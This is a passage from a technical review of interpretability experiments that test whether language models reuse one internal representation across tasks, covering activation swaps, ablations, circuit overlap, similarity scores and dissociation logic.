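or 41% of pairs. If the roles stand or fall together, joint success can be as high as 80%. It can also be as low as 20%, if the failures of the four roles never fall on the same pair. A summary that says "80% success in every role" is compatible with all of these.

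With real data, the analyst can estimate the independent case by shuffling. The analyst randomly reassigns each role's successes among the pairs, keeping the number of successes in each role fixed, then counts the pairs that succeed in every role. Repeating this several thousand times gives the range of counts to expect if the roles are unrelated. An observed count well above that range shows that success is linked across roles.

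Gurnee and colleagues report success by function, not by pair, but they also print a grid of every trial's outcome, so readers can count the pairs that succeeded in every function. The totals alone give only a range for that count. The 42 country successes leave six failures, so between six and ten of the twelve pairs succeeded in all four functions, depending on whether the failures fell on six different pairs or only two. If success in one function were unrelated to success in the others, and all four had equal success rates, the expected count would be about seven. For months and animals, the 34 successes allow anything from zero to eight of the 24 pairs.

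Twelve pairs also provide less information than twelve independent observations. With four countries, each country appears in six of the twelve ordered pairs, so one poorly estimated direction can make half of the swaps fail in every role. Successes and failures would then cluster even without reuse. Adding countries would help more than adding new wordings of the same prompts.

### Joint success without a single code

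Suppose each of the four roles uses a separate copy, and a swap changes all four answers only because its direction overlaps with every copy. The successes will still tend to occur together, because some edits are larger than others and the model knows some countries better. Success can therefore be correlated across roles without a shared representation.

A swap may also change something broader than the intended content. *JLence*, an unreviewed reproduction of the J-lens experiments on small open models, reports that swapping France for China changed the capital, language, continent and currency together. The same swap should not affect the answer to a question about Germany's capital. This held on Qwen2.5-7B, where the probability of "Beijing" stayed near 0.005. But on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008. On the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9b, the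 top answer changed from "Berlin" at 0.58 to "Beijing" at 0.72, a stronger effect than on the France prompt, where "Beijing" reached only 0.42.

An experimenter who looked only at the four France prompts would have counted the Gemma result as a complete success. The Germany result suggests that the edit replaced something like "European country" with "China". The four roles may still have read one code with that broader content, or the edit may have been large enough to disturb several encodings at once. *JLence* also tested replacing Spanish with French, a swap that had left story continuations unchanged in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all three of these smaller models, the continuation switched to French. Either the smaller models use the direction for more purposes, or the intervention was less specific in them. The sixteen functions of Gurnee and colleagues can't rule out such a broad effect,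 because they all depend on the swapped argument, so every output should change.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* raises the possibility that the model instead derives a general "Frenchness" from the prompt, separately derives that the answer should be a capital city, and adds the two to get "Paris", without looking up the capital of France. Replacing the Frenchness would then change the capital, the language and the continent together. The later computations would still share one representation, but it would encode Frenchness rather than the country, and they would be additions instead of lookups. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely because swapping the country usually works better than swapping the answer in the relevant layers. On some prompts in the Qwen replication, though, the two swaps worked about equally well.

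### Moving the question instead of the content

Earlier studies applied the same logic to whole activations. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) built fifteen datasets in which each prompt contains a context, such as a short story, and a request for one item from it. They moved the request from one run to another and left the context in place. Any request in a dataset makes sense with any of its contexts, so the correct answer is known for every combination.

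Suppose the donor prompt asks for the city in one story, and the base prompt asks for the main character in another story, about Bob in Paris. The experimenters copied the donor's residual stream at the last token position into the base run. If the copied vector encodes the request and the rest of the model can apply it to a new context, the base run should output "Paris" instead of "Bob". The donor run would output the city in its own story.

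In Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, the result depended on the layer. Copying before layer 13 left the base answer unchanged, while copying after layer 27 produced the donor's own answer, because the vector already held it by then. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the donor's question about the base story as accurately as it answered ordinary prompts. Variengien and Winsor call this effect request-patching. They tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, each only on tasks it could already solve with more than 70% accuracy. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the model gave the recombined answer at least 70% of the probability it normally gives a correct answer. The effect seemed absent in large models on an abstract pattern-completion task.

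It also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, which suggests that the vector represents the meaning of the request and not its wording. The experiment is evidence that requests share a common format that later layers can apply to many contexts. It is weaker evidence that one piece of content serves several roles. A request for the city and a request for the character retrieve different details, which the story states in different words, so each request could lead the model to a different token. The experimenters also did not isolate a code, since they moved the entire vector at the last position.

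In Pythia-2.8b, different components can process representations that share a common format. Some attention heads contributed the city's name to the answer only when it was a particular city, such as Cusco. The model could therefore answer the same request correctly for two stories using different heads.

### One answer in several vocabularies

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) used a design closer to the France test in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, moving the content and leaving the operation that uses it in place. They gave models a few labeled examples of a task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and then a new case. Some prompts labeled the answers "true" and "false", while others used arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog". They hypothesized that a model first infers the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the labels, then converts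 it into the labels used in the examples.

In a typical trial, the donor run used "true" and "false" as its answer words and answered "true". The base run had a different test case, used "cat" for true and "dog" for false, and answered "dog". If the base run can convert the donor's answer into its own answer words, copying the donor's last-token activation into the base run should yield "cat", a word that neither run produced.

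In Gemma-7B, such answers were rare when the experimenters copied at layers 1 to 17. At layers 18 to 20, these answers appeared in at least 70% of trials for nearly all label sets. At later layers, the donor's own word, "true", gradually replaced them. Tao and colleagues found a similar sequence in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and across five datasets covering entailment, sentiment and news topics.

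With two labels, any disturbance that made the model choose the other label would count as a success, so a rate of 70% is weaker evidence than it seems. The news task is a harder test because it has four classes. On that task, the effect sometimes faded at an earlier layer, and some outputs were words outside either set of labels, such as "science" or "technology" for the class labeled "sci/tech". In those cases the model had received the meaning of the answer but failed to convert it to the new labels.

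Tao and colleagues also tested whether the copied vector might contain a description of the donor's test case instead of its answer, leaving the base run to solve the case afresh. They changed the donor's task but kept the inputs and labels the same. For example, the donor's task was to detect negation, while the base run's task was still to judge whether one sentence followed from the other. If the base run solved the copied case itself, it would give the answer to its own task. In all but one setting, the donor task's answer appeared clearly more often than the 50% expected by chance, at layers where the transfer between vocabularies still worked. This evidence is weaker than the main experiment's because the rates and the best layers varied more.

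The study gives fairly good evidence that a model can use one internal representation of an answer to name it in several ways. But the roles tested all convert an answer into a label. Finding a capital and finding a language differ more than these roles do, and a model could share one representation among its naming operations while keeping separate copies for its lookups. The experimenters also copied the full vector, so they did not identify which part of it carried the answer.

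### Driving a role and needing the code

A successful swap shows that the code can drive the role, because changing only the code's value changes the answer to match. If the same swap works in four roles and doesn't affect the controls, the code can drive all four. This doesn't show that the code is necessary for any of them.

In a simplified, invented example, the language lookup adds up support for each country from two sources, a shared code with strength *s* and a private copy with strength *p*, and outputs the language of the country with the higher total. On an ordinary prompt, France has *s* + *p* and Japan has 0. A swap at normal strength moves *s* to Japan but leaves *p* with France, so the answer becomes "Japanese" if *s* is greater than *p*.

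At double strength, France is left with *p* − *s* and Japan has 2*s*, so the swap succeeds whenever *p* is less than 3*s*, even if the private copy is more than twice as strong as the shared code. This could explain some of the additional successes that Gurnee and colleagues obtained at double strength. If the experimenter removes the shared code instead of swapping it, France keeps *p*, Japan has 0, and the model still answers "French".

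## Shared directions, shared components and shared geometry

Making the same swap in several prompts tests whether their computations use the same directions. Much of the published evidence for reuse is weaker. Some studies show that two tasks depend on the same attention heads or neurons. Others show that two sets of activations have the same geometry, so a rotation would map one onto the other. Either result is possible in a model that keeps separate representations of France for looking up its capital and its language.

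### Two tasks that use the same attention heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT2-Medium, an early and fairly small model. In one, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert, the next begins "Robert gave a ring to", and the correct continuation is "Matthew". In the other, the prompt lists three colored objects and ends with a question about the color of one of them. In both tasks, the model must choose a word from the prompt and copy it.

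To find the important heads, the experimenters replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a slightly different prompt. They let the change reach only chosen later parts of the model and measured its effect on the answer. Among the top 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were common to both. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late "mover heads" copy a word into the answer, but the steps in between differ. In the name task, three "inhibition heads" steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and another head directly lowers that name's score. In the color task, three other heads pass on which object the question is about.

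GPT2-Medium always answered the color question with one of the three listed colors, but it chose the correct one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over both the right and wrong colors. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the score-lowering head to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters supplied the information about which colors were wrong. Redirecting the inhibition heads alone was more informative. This raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the analysis of the name task. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore works in a task where the model doesn't normally use it well. This is good evidence of a reused mechanism, but it carries a name in one task and a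 color in the other.

The amount of overlap depends on the tasks and the model. For prompts such as "The capital of France is", only 4 of the 16 important components also appeared in the other two tasks, and all four were mover heads. In GPT2-Large, five of the ten most important heads for the name task were also among the ten most important for the color task. In GPT2-XL, none were, although some heads did the same kind of work in both tasks. Low overlap doesn't rule out a shared code, since a larger model has more heads that could read it.

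### Whether the common components are specific to the tasks

A high overlap is weak evidence that two tasks are solved the same way if unrelated tasks also share most of their components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined this with six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name task and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they ranked the attention heads and feedforward blocks by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components that were in the top 10% for at least half of its examples.

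They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on every task. For a task *A*, the specificity gap is

gap(*A*) = drop on *A* without *A*'s circuit − mean drop on *A* without another task's circuit

Removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. The average gap was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on which of two methods ranked the components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were feedforward blocks, which probably do work that every task needs.

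Circuits made of individual neurons inside the feedforward blocks were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But the neurons that mattered differed from one example to the next. In the median case, the task's circuit covered about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a single example, compared with 78% to 89% for whole components.

Li and Subramani object that earlier studies, including the one by Merullo and colleagues, can't distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This is a fair criticism of the 78% figure by itself, but it applies less to the repair experiment. Merullo and colleagues also found much lower overlap with two other tasks. However, Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, and feedforward blocks made up most of the common core in Llama-3.2-3B.

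Overlap figures also depend heavily on the ranking method. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The circuits their two methods found for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while the circuits one of the methods found for different tasks had an index of 0.56. A percentage of shared components is therefore hard to interpret without the same method's result for unrelated tasks.

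### The same arithmetic as an equation, as code and in words

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as equations, Python code and word problems. For each format, they ranked feedforward neurons in the later layers at the last position before the answer. They then kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

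In Llama-3-8B, replacing these shared neurons' activations with average values sharply reduced the arithmetic score, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the score when the experimenters replaced the other late feedforward neurons' activations with averages. They left attention and the earlier layers unchanged, so the result applies only to the last part of the calculation.

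Naganna and colleagues also looked for calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats use one circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state.

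A simpler explanation is that the copied activations contain the finished answer. A linear probe could read the answer at the last position from layer 19, and the copied neurons came from layer 16 onwards. Copying in the answer would correct the output even if the model had calculated it differently in each format. Using a donor with different numbers would help to test this. If the model then gave the donor's answer, the neurons would be carrying the result and not just restoring a working state. Naganna and colleagues describe such a control but discuss results only for matched donors and random neurons.

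They also classified each neuron by the arithmetic patterns it responds to, such as results in a certain range. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same classification in all three formats. This is well above chance, but it suggests that a neuron can be important in several formats and still function somewhat differently in each.

### How one head can carry two codes

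An attention head's output is a vector, so it can carry several codes at once. Suppose a head copies two numbers, each 1 for France and −1 for Japan, from the World Cup clue to the position where the model answers. The capital lookup uses only the first number, and the language lookup uses only the second.

For France, the head writes (1, 1). If an experimenter sets the head's output to zero, both lookups fail, so a comparison of components shows complete overlap. But if the experimenter swaps only the first number, making the output (−1, 1), the model gives "Tokyo" as the capital and still gives "French" as the language. The two lookups therefore use separate copies of the country, although the same head writes both.

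*E10 — Cross-Task Overlap*, a short guide to testing for reused representations, makes the same distinction between counting shared attention heads and comparing the directions they use. It recommends learning a subspace on one task and testing it on another, and measuring the angles between the subspaces learned on each task. The angles alone aren't enough, because two subspaces can overlap geometrically and still encode different information.

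### Why similarity scores can't detect a rotation

A common way to compare two sets of activations is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let *X* hold the activations from one condition, with one row per input and the average subtracted, and let *Y* hold the activations for the matching inputs in another condition. The linear version of the score is

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the inputs have the same arrangement relative to one another, apart from overall scale.

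CKA can be computed between the two copies in the example. The capital lookup's copy is (1, 0) for France and (−1, 0) for Japan, and the language lookup's copy is (0, 1) for France and (0, −1) for Japan. All three norms in the formula equal 2, so CKA = 4/(2 × 2) = 1. This is the maximum score, even though the copies share no direction and swapping one leaves the other unchanged.

The score is also 1 if *Y* = *XQ* for any rotation matrix *Q*, because *Q* changes none of the norms. Representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between inputs in the two conditions, has the same limitation because a rotation preserves distances. These scores can show that two conditions arrange their contents alike, but not whether the conditions use the same directions.

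### Normalized recovery

The direct test is to learn a subspace in condition *A* and use it for swaps in condition *B*. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, did this with distributed alignment search, the method from earlier that adjusts a subspace until swaps have the predicted effect. They measured transfer by normalized recovery:

*τ*(*A*→*B*) = [acc(*A*'s subspace in *B*) − acc(random subspace in *B*)] / [acc(*B*'s subspace in *B*) − acc(random subspace in *B*)]

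Here acc is the proportion of swaps after which the model produces the donor's complete answer. The random subspace has the same number of dimensions and lies among the directions in which *B*'s activations vary most. A *τ* of 0 means *A*'s subspace works no better than the random one, and a *τ* of 1 means it works as well as *B*'s own.

Suppose swaps in *B* succeed 80% of the time with *B*'s own subspace, 50% with *A*'s and 5% with a random one. Then

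*τ* = (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

If *B*'s own subspace had reached only 65%, the same 50% would give *τ* = 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The normalization matters because some conditions are harder to control than others, but it can hide a weak effect. If *B*'s own subspace succeeds in only 10% of swaps, a *τ* of 1 means little, so the raw accuracies should appear alongside it.

In this test, both the base and the donor activations come from *B*. A high *τ* therefore shows that *A*'s subspace covers the directions that matter in *B*, but *A* and *B* could still arrange the contents differently within it. If France is (1, 0) and Japan is (0, 1) in *A*, and the two are swapped in *B*, both conditions use the same plane and *τ* is 1, but copying France from *A* would insert Japan in *B*. Taking the donor from *A* and the base from *B* would reveal the difference.

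### Numbers from text and images in Gemma

Juan and colleagues asked whether a model represents the answer 52 the same way when it solves 17 + 35 in text as when it solves 91 − 39 in an image. They used Gemma4-12B-it, which processes text and images in one residual stream. The four conditions were addition and subtraction, each presented in text and in images. All answers were between 0 and 99, and they kept only calculations that the model got right in both text and images.

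In each condition, they learned a 22-dimensional subspace at layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the answer. Swaps within a condition produced the donor's complete number in 69.3% to 86.2% of cases. Using one condition's subspace in another gave these average recoveries:

- 77.3% for a different operation in the same modality, such as addition and subtraction in text;
- 53.2% for the same operation in the other modality;
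- 45.5% over all eight transfers between text and images, with a range from 23.4% to 69.2%.

Addition and subtraction thus use largely the same directions within a modality, while text and images share much less. Subspaces from images recovered 57.7% of the effect in text, but subspaces from text recovered only 33.4% in images. This asymmetry can't mean that one subspace contains the other, which is how *E10 — Cross-Task Overlap* interprets such asymmetries, because both have 22 dimensions and would then be identical. Juan and colleagues suggest that a difference in scale may contribute. The change in the activation from one number to another is only about 0.65 times as large in images as in text.

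They then looked for a rotation that would relate the two modalities. For a base and a donor in condition *A*, write Δ*z*(*A*) for the difference between their coordinates in *A*'s subspace. This is the change that turns, say, 52 into 71. The experimenters chose one rotation *Q* and one positive number *α* to minimize

Σ ‖Δ*z*(*B*) − *αQ*Δ*z*(*A*)‖²

over matching pairs. *Q* may include a reflection, but it can't stretch some directions more than others. They applied the converted change to *B*'s activation and tested it on calculations that they hadn't used in the fit. The averages for the same operation across modalities were:

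| Intervention | Normalized recovery |
|---|---|
| *A*'s subspace used directly in *B* | 53.2% |
| Fitted rotation | 71.8% |
| Fitted rotation and scaling | 91.4% |
| Any linear map | 96.3% |
| Scaling without rotation | 0.6% |
| Random rotation, with or without scaling | Below 1% |

A general linear map has far more freedom than a rotation with one scale factor but performed only slightly better, so the relation between text and image numbers is close to a uniform rotation and rescaling. The fitted maps can also be chained. For example, combining a map that changes the modality with one that changes the operation gives a map from addition in text to subtraction in images. Such combinations averaged 79.9% recovery, compared with 80.7% for maps fitted directly.

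The table gives limited evidence about directions because the aligned intervention edits within the subspace learned in *B* and takes only the change of number from *A*. The rise from 53.2% to 91.4% is not due to the rotation alone, since the edit also switches from *A*'s directions to *B*'s.

Second, the failure of scaling without rotation is only weak evidence that text and images use different directions. Distributed alignment search finds a subspace, but its axes within that subspace are arbitrary. Two training runs could find the same subspace with different axes, and copying coordinates from one to the other would then fail. The stronger evidence is the 53.2% from direct reuse, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

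In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), Wu, Yu and colleagues propose that language models place equivalent inputs from different languages and data types near one another in a shared space. They found that sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced similar activations in the intermediate layers, and that interventions in the shared space on one type of data predictably changed outputs for others. The Gemma result is consistent with this because layer 43 is near the end of the model. But it shows that nearness or similarity doesn't establish that an edit will transfer in full.

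Both lines of work vary how the content enters the model but not its role. In all four Gemma conditions, the model outputs the number as its answer.

### Ruling out the digit about to be printed

The four conditions could also resemble each other only because the model is about to print the same digit, which is a serious concern at layer 43. Gemma writes 52 as two tokens, "5" and then "2", and an edit that pushes towards "5" would look the same whether the number came from an addition or an image.

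Each digit has its own row in the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into word scores. With their average subtracted, the ten digit rows span nine dimensions. Only the part of the activation that lies in these dimensions directly affects which digit scores highest. Juan and colleagues divided each 22-dimensional subspace into nine "readout" directions, which contain all of its overlap with those nine dimensions, and 13 "hidden" directions, which have none.

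The readout directions were essential for controlling the answer. Removing the digit dimensions from the subspaces reduced the swap success rate from 69.5–86.5% to less than 1%, while removing nine random dimensions instead left it at 33.9–79.1%. Swapping only the hidden directions produced the donor's complete answer in 3.2–6.4% of cases.

The hidden directions nevertheless contained information about the whole number. The experimenters fitted a rotation to align these directions between conditions, using 80 of the 100 possible results. On the other 20, they matched the right number 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. Random subspaces that also had no effect on the digit scores gave 38.3%, so information about the number was fairly widespread outside the readout. When the experimenters shuffled the number labels before fitting, accuracy fell to 5.2%, so a rotation can't simply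 match any set of points to any other.

A further experiment tested whether the model uses this information. The experimenters combined the readout directions from a run with one answer, such as 52, with the hidden directions from a run with another answer that began with the same digit, such as 57. The edited model still began with "5", with a probability of 0.965 compared with 0.963 when both parts came from 52. They then supplied the "5" and let the model continue without further edits. In 77.6% of cases, its most likely next digit was the second digit of the answer that supplied the hidden directions, "7" in this example. The average probability of that digit was 0.737, compared with 0.010 when both parts came from 52. Hidden directions from an unrelated number with the same first digit raised that probability only to 0.020.

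The subspace therefore holds more than the digit about to be printed. The cross-modal transfer probably includes this extra information, because success required the complete number and the readout directions alone rarely determined the second digit. Juan and colleagues didn't report transferring only the hidden directions between conditions, which would have tested this directly.

The hidden directions could still hold the text that the model is going to write next. When the experimenters gave the model a prompt that asked it only to repeat a number, they found much of the same geometry in these directions. They conclude only that the directions hold a numerical result that the model is preparing to produce. To show a more general code for numbers, an experimenter would need to show that the same swap also changes the model's answers to other questions about the result, such as whether it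 is even or exceeds 50.

A second model, Ministral-3-14B, gave similar but weaker results. Swaps within a condition produced the complete answer in only 30–40% of cases. Changing the hidden directions redirected the next digit in 38.9% of cases, whereas the model produced that same digit in 5.3% of cases without the change.

### Whether a rotated code counts as reused

A computation in a trained network reads its input through fixed weights. If the capital lookup responds to France encoded along one direction, it won't respond in the same way to France encoded along another unless the network first converts the second encoding into the first. The definition at the start requires every role to use the same readout *g*, so a rotated copy is a separate code with the same geometry.

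An edit along the directions that text uses would change only part of the effect in images, and a monitor that reads those directions could miss the same content when it comes from an image. A researcher can use the rotation to convert the edit or the monitor for images, but must first learn the rotation from examples of both text and images.

Matching geometry may also arise without reuse. Any good representation of numbers is likely to put 52 closer to 53 than to 90, so two codes that the network learned independently could have similar shapes. Finding that the maps between conditions combine correctly doesn't rule this out. They will combine correctly if each condition has its own rotated version of the same geometry, whether or not any later computation uses a common code.

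Juan and colleagues found further evidence that the geometry is consistent. They replaced the twelve separate maps between the hidden directions with a single common frame and one orientation and scale for each condition. With this setup, they identified unseen numbers in 74.8% of cases, about as often as with the separate maps. This makes a coincidental match between individual pairs less likely, but the experimenters calculated the common frame, and they don't show that the model itself converts the activations into it.

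Finding that conversion inside the network would make the case for reuse much stronger. Some component might rotate the image code into the text code, or rotate both into a third code that later computations use. Direct reuse should then rise towards 100% at the layer after the conversion, without any fitted map. If direct reuse stays low at every layer where the content affects the answer, the conditions share a geometry but have separate codes.

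## Removing the code to see which roles need it

An experimenter also removes the code and measures how much worse the model becomes at each role, because a successful swap doesn't show that a role needs the code. If the model then fails at the capital, language and continent roles but still performs the host role, which doesn't depend on the winner, the country code is selectively necessary for the first three.

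Removal means replacing the value in the code with a neutral one. Let the columns of *R* span the country subspace, as in distributed alignment search, and let *m* be the average of the coordinates *R*ᵀ*h* over many countries. The intervention is

*h*′ = *h* + *R*(*m* − *R*ᵀ*h*)

The experimenter can replace the part of the activation *h* that lies in the subspace with its mean over many countries, so that the subspace no longer represents France in particular and the rest of the activation stays the same. For a single direction *v* of length one, the experimenter can also set the component along it to zero, which gives *h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*.

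A swap that puts Japan into the code also takes France out, so it can show that a role doesn't need the code. If the role still gives its original answer after a complete swap, it didn't need the code at the swapped positions.

### A table of damage

The results of several removals fit in a table with one row for each intervention and one column for each role. Each entry is the damage:

*D*(*i*, *r*) = accuracy on role *r* normally − accuracy on role *r* under intervention *i*

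Here is an invented example, in percentage points:

| Intervention | Capital | Language | Continent | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove code A | 60 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Remove code B | 62 | 55 | 48 | 6 |
| Remove a random direction | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The selectivity score compares the damage to a target role with the worst damage to any other:

*S*(*i*, *r*) = *D*(*i*, *r*) − largest *D*(*i*, *q*) over all other roles *q*

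With the capital as the target, code A scores 60 − 12 = 48, code B scores 62 − 55 = 7, and the random direction scores 3 − 4 = −1. Code A looks like a private copy for the capital lookup. Code B's low score isn't evidence against reuse, because removing a shared code should damage several roles. The score for a predicted group of roles is the smallest damage inside the group minus the largest damage outside it. If the prediction is that capital, language and continent share the code, code B scores 48 − 6 = 42 and code A scores 8 − 5 = 3.

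The experimenter has to choose the group before looking at the results. Four roles can form fourteen groups that leave at least one role out, and the best of fourteen scores may look impressive by chance.

Raw drops in accuracy can also mislead when guessing works better in one role than in another. Suppose that, without the country information, a model would still get the continent right 35% of the time by answering "Europe", but the language only 5% of the time. If removing the code lowers accuracy from 95% to 65% in the continent role and from 95% to 50% in the language role, each role has lost half of what it could lose (30 of 60 points for continent and 45 of 90 for language), even though the raw drop is larger for language.

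### Single and double dissociation

If an intervention damages one role and spares another, the result is a single dissociation. The term comes from neuropsychology, which draws similar inferences from patients with brain damage. A single dissociation doesn't show that only the damaged role uses the code, because that role may be harder or more easily disturbed.

Suppose that the language and continent lookups read the same code, which normally has a strength of 1. The language lookup needs a strength of at least 0.7, and the continent lookup needs at least 0.3. An ablation that removes half of the code leaves 0.5, so the language lookup fails while the continent lookup still works. A dissociation between two roles can therefore occur even when they share one code.

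In a double dissociation, one intervention damages the language role and spares the continent role, and another does the reverse. If both roles get worse as the shared code weakens, weakening it can't produce both results, because a code too weak for the continent lookup is also too weak for the language lookup. In that case, a double dissociation rules out the explanation that one role is just more fragile.

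If removing one code damages only the capital role and removing another damages only the language role, the model probably keeps separate copies. If the interventions instead block two different routes from one code, we would expect the same pattern even though the roles share that code. The main evidence for a shared code is that removing it damages all the roles predicted to use it but spares a control role. The control role should be at least as fragile as the others, which the experimenter can check by adding random noise to the activations and noting which role fails first.

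### The same fact in different tasks

The Spanish-to-French and line-length swaps that Gurnee and colleagues made in Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, show such splits across seven tasks:

| Fact | Task | Does the J-lens detect the fact? | Does the swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a passage | Name it | Yes | Yes |
| | Answer a question that depends on it | Yes | Yes |
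| | Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| | Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | No |
| Length of a line | State it | Yes | Yes |
| | Give the first letter of the number | Yes, at the most positions | Yes |
| | Break the line at the right place | Hardly ever | No |

The swap changed the answers to language-dependent questions about quite different facts. The word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro changed from "Peseta" to "Franc". But writing Spanish must use information about the language that the swap didn't reach, which counts against the hypothesis that one code serves every role.

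The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the continuation could still have relied on the passage. If the continuation read the same J-lens direction at the passage's positions, writing and naming would differ only in where they read the code. Extending the swap to the passage would test this.

Swapping the Spanish and French coordinates at every position wouldn't show whether the language-switch task relies on this code. In a Spanish passage with one French sentence, the Spanish sentences would get the French value and the French sentence would get the Spanish one. The coordinates would still indicate a language switch, so "Yes" would be the expected answer even if the model relied entirely on this code. Setting both coordinates to the same fixed values at every position would remove the difference between the sentences and make a fairer test.

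The line-length result is also weak because swapping numbers that are hardly present might have little effect on the line breaks anyway. The numbers' absence is more informative. In one passage, the J-lens found number words at twenty positions when the model had to give the length, and at still more when it had to give the first letter. It found none when the model only had to continue the text, but the model still broke the line at about the right place. Line breaking therefore doesn't need the number code that the other two tasks use. Inserting that code during the continuation would show whether it can affect the break at all.

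A similar contrast appears with grammar, in a passage where the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and the J-lens didn't show "adjective" anywhere in the passage. When the model was asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions. The experimenters didn't intervene in this case, so it shows only that the label was absent from the J-lens output while the model used the property.

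All of these are single dissociations. A double dissociation for language would also need an intervention that makes the model continue in French while it still names the language as Spanish. For line length, it would need one that moves the line break without changing the reported number.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the tasks that need the J-space as flexible processing and those that don't as automatic. They suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of "automatic" in a language model. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition and predict nothing. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

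### Fourteen tasks without the J-space

Besides swapping individual facts, Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-lens content all at once. At every token position, across a band of layers, they zeroed the components along the ten most strongly active J-lens directions. They exempted any word that was among the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, so that the ablation wouldn't just delete the answer. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers. As a control, they removed random directions over the medium range.

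The ablation removed the intended kind of content. On 50 two-hop questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has, accuracy fell from near its ceiling to near zero under heavy ablation. On ordinary text, most predictions changed much less. Those that changed often depended on something the model had inferred from context, such as the nationality of the botanist a species was named after. The model still wrote fluently, but its continuation was more generic.

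The fourteen tasks divided as follows:

| Effect of ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even when heavy | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
| Scores well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-hop questions, translating, writing sonnets |
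| Much larger loss when the model answers directly than when it writes out its reasoning | School math problems (GSM8K), in two versions |

The comparison with Haiku partly answers the objection that the damaged tasks are simply harder. If the ablation had only made Sonnet weaker in general, its scores should have resembled Haiku's. Instead they fell below Haiku's on some tasks and stayed close to normal on others. But this argument depends on Sonnet normally scoring well above Haiku on the spared tasks. If Haiku classifies sentiment nearly as well as Sonnet, that task is easy, and Sonnet would probably still do it well after many kinds of disturbance. The chart of the fourteen tasks also omits the random-direction control, which appears only for two-hop questions and ordinary text.

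The form of the answer may also explain which tasks were damaged. Nearly all the spared tasks ask the model to choose from a few options or copy from the prompt, while most of the damaged ones ask it to produce its own answer. Exam questions and trivia questions both test factual knowledge, but only performance on the trivia questions dropped. The exemption for the ten most likely next tokens may have contributed to this difference. In a multiple-choice question, the letters A to D are probably all among those ten, so the ablation doesn't remove their directions where the model answers. In a long answer, the exemption doesn't protect words that the model is planning but won't say until later.

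The math problems make a better comparison because the questions are identical. When the model writes out its steps, it can read the intermediate results from its own text. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that writing the steps makes the model depend less on the J-space to hold those results. This fits the results, although answering directly is harder even without ablation.

Even if the ablation damaged some tasks and spared others, that wouldn't show that the damaged tasks share a code. The ablation removes whichever ten directions are active, and these may represent "spider" in one prompt and the theme of a sonnet in another. *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, a commentary by Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), raises the possibility that some representations are accessible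 because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for creative writing. Each kind might become accessible through its own mechanism and have little influence on the other, and the same ablation would still damage both tasks.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a further experiment with closer controls. They removed the ten strongest directions over a narrower band of layers while several Claude models described their own stream of consciousness. The models used much less language of sensation and feeling, while other perturbations of the same size left it close to normal. In stories, removing the directions also reduced this language but lowered the graded quality only slightly. Measuring both properties in the same text avoids comparing an easy prompt with a hard one.

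### When one role feeds another

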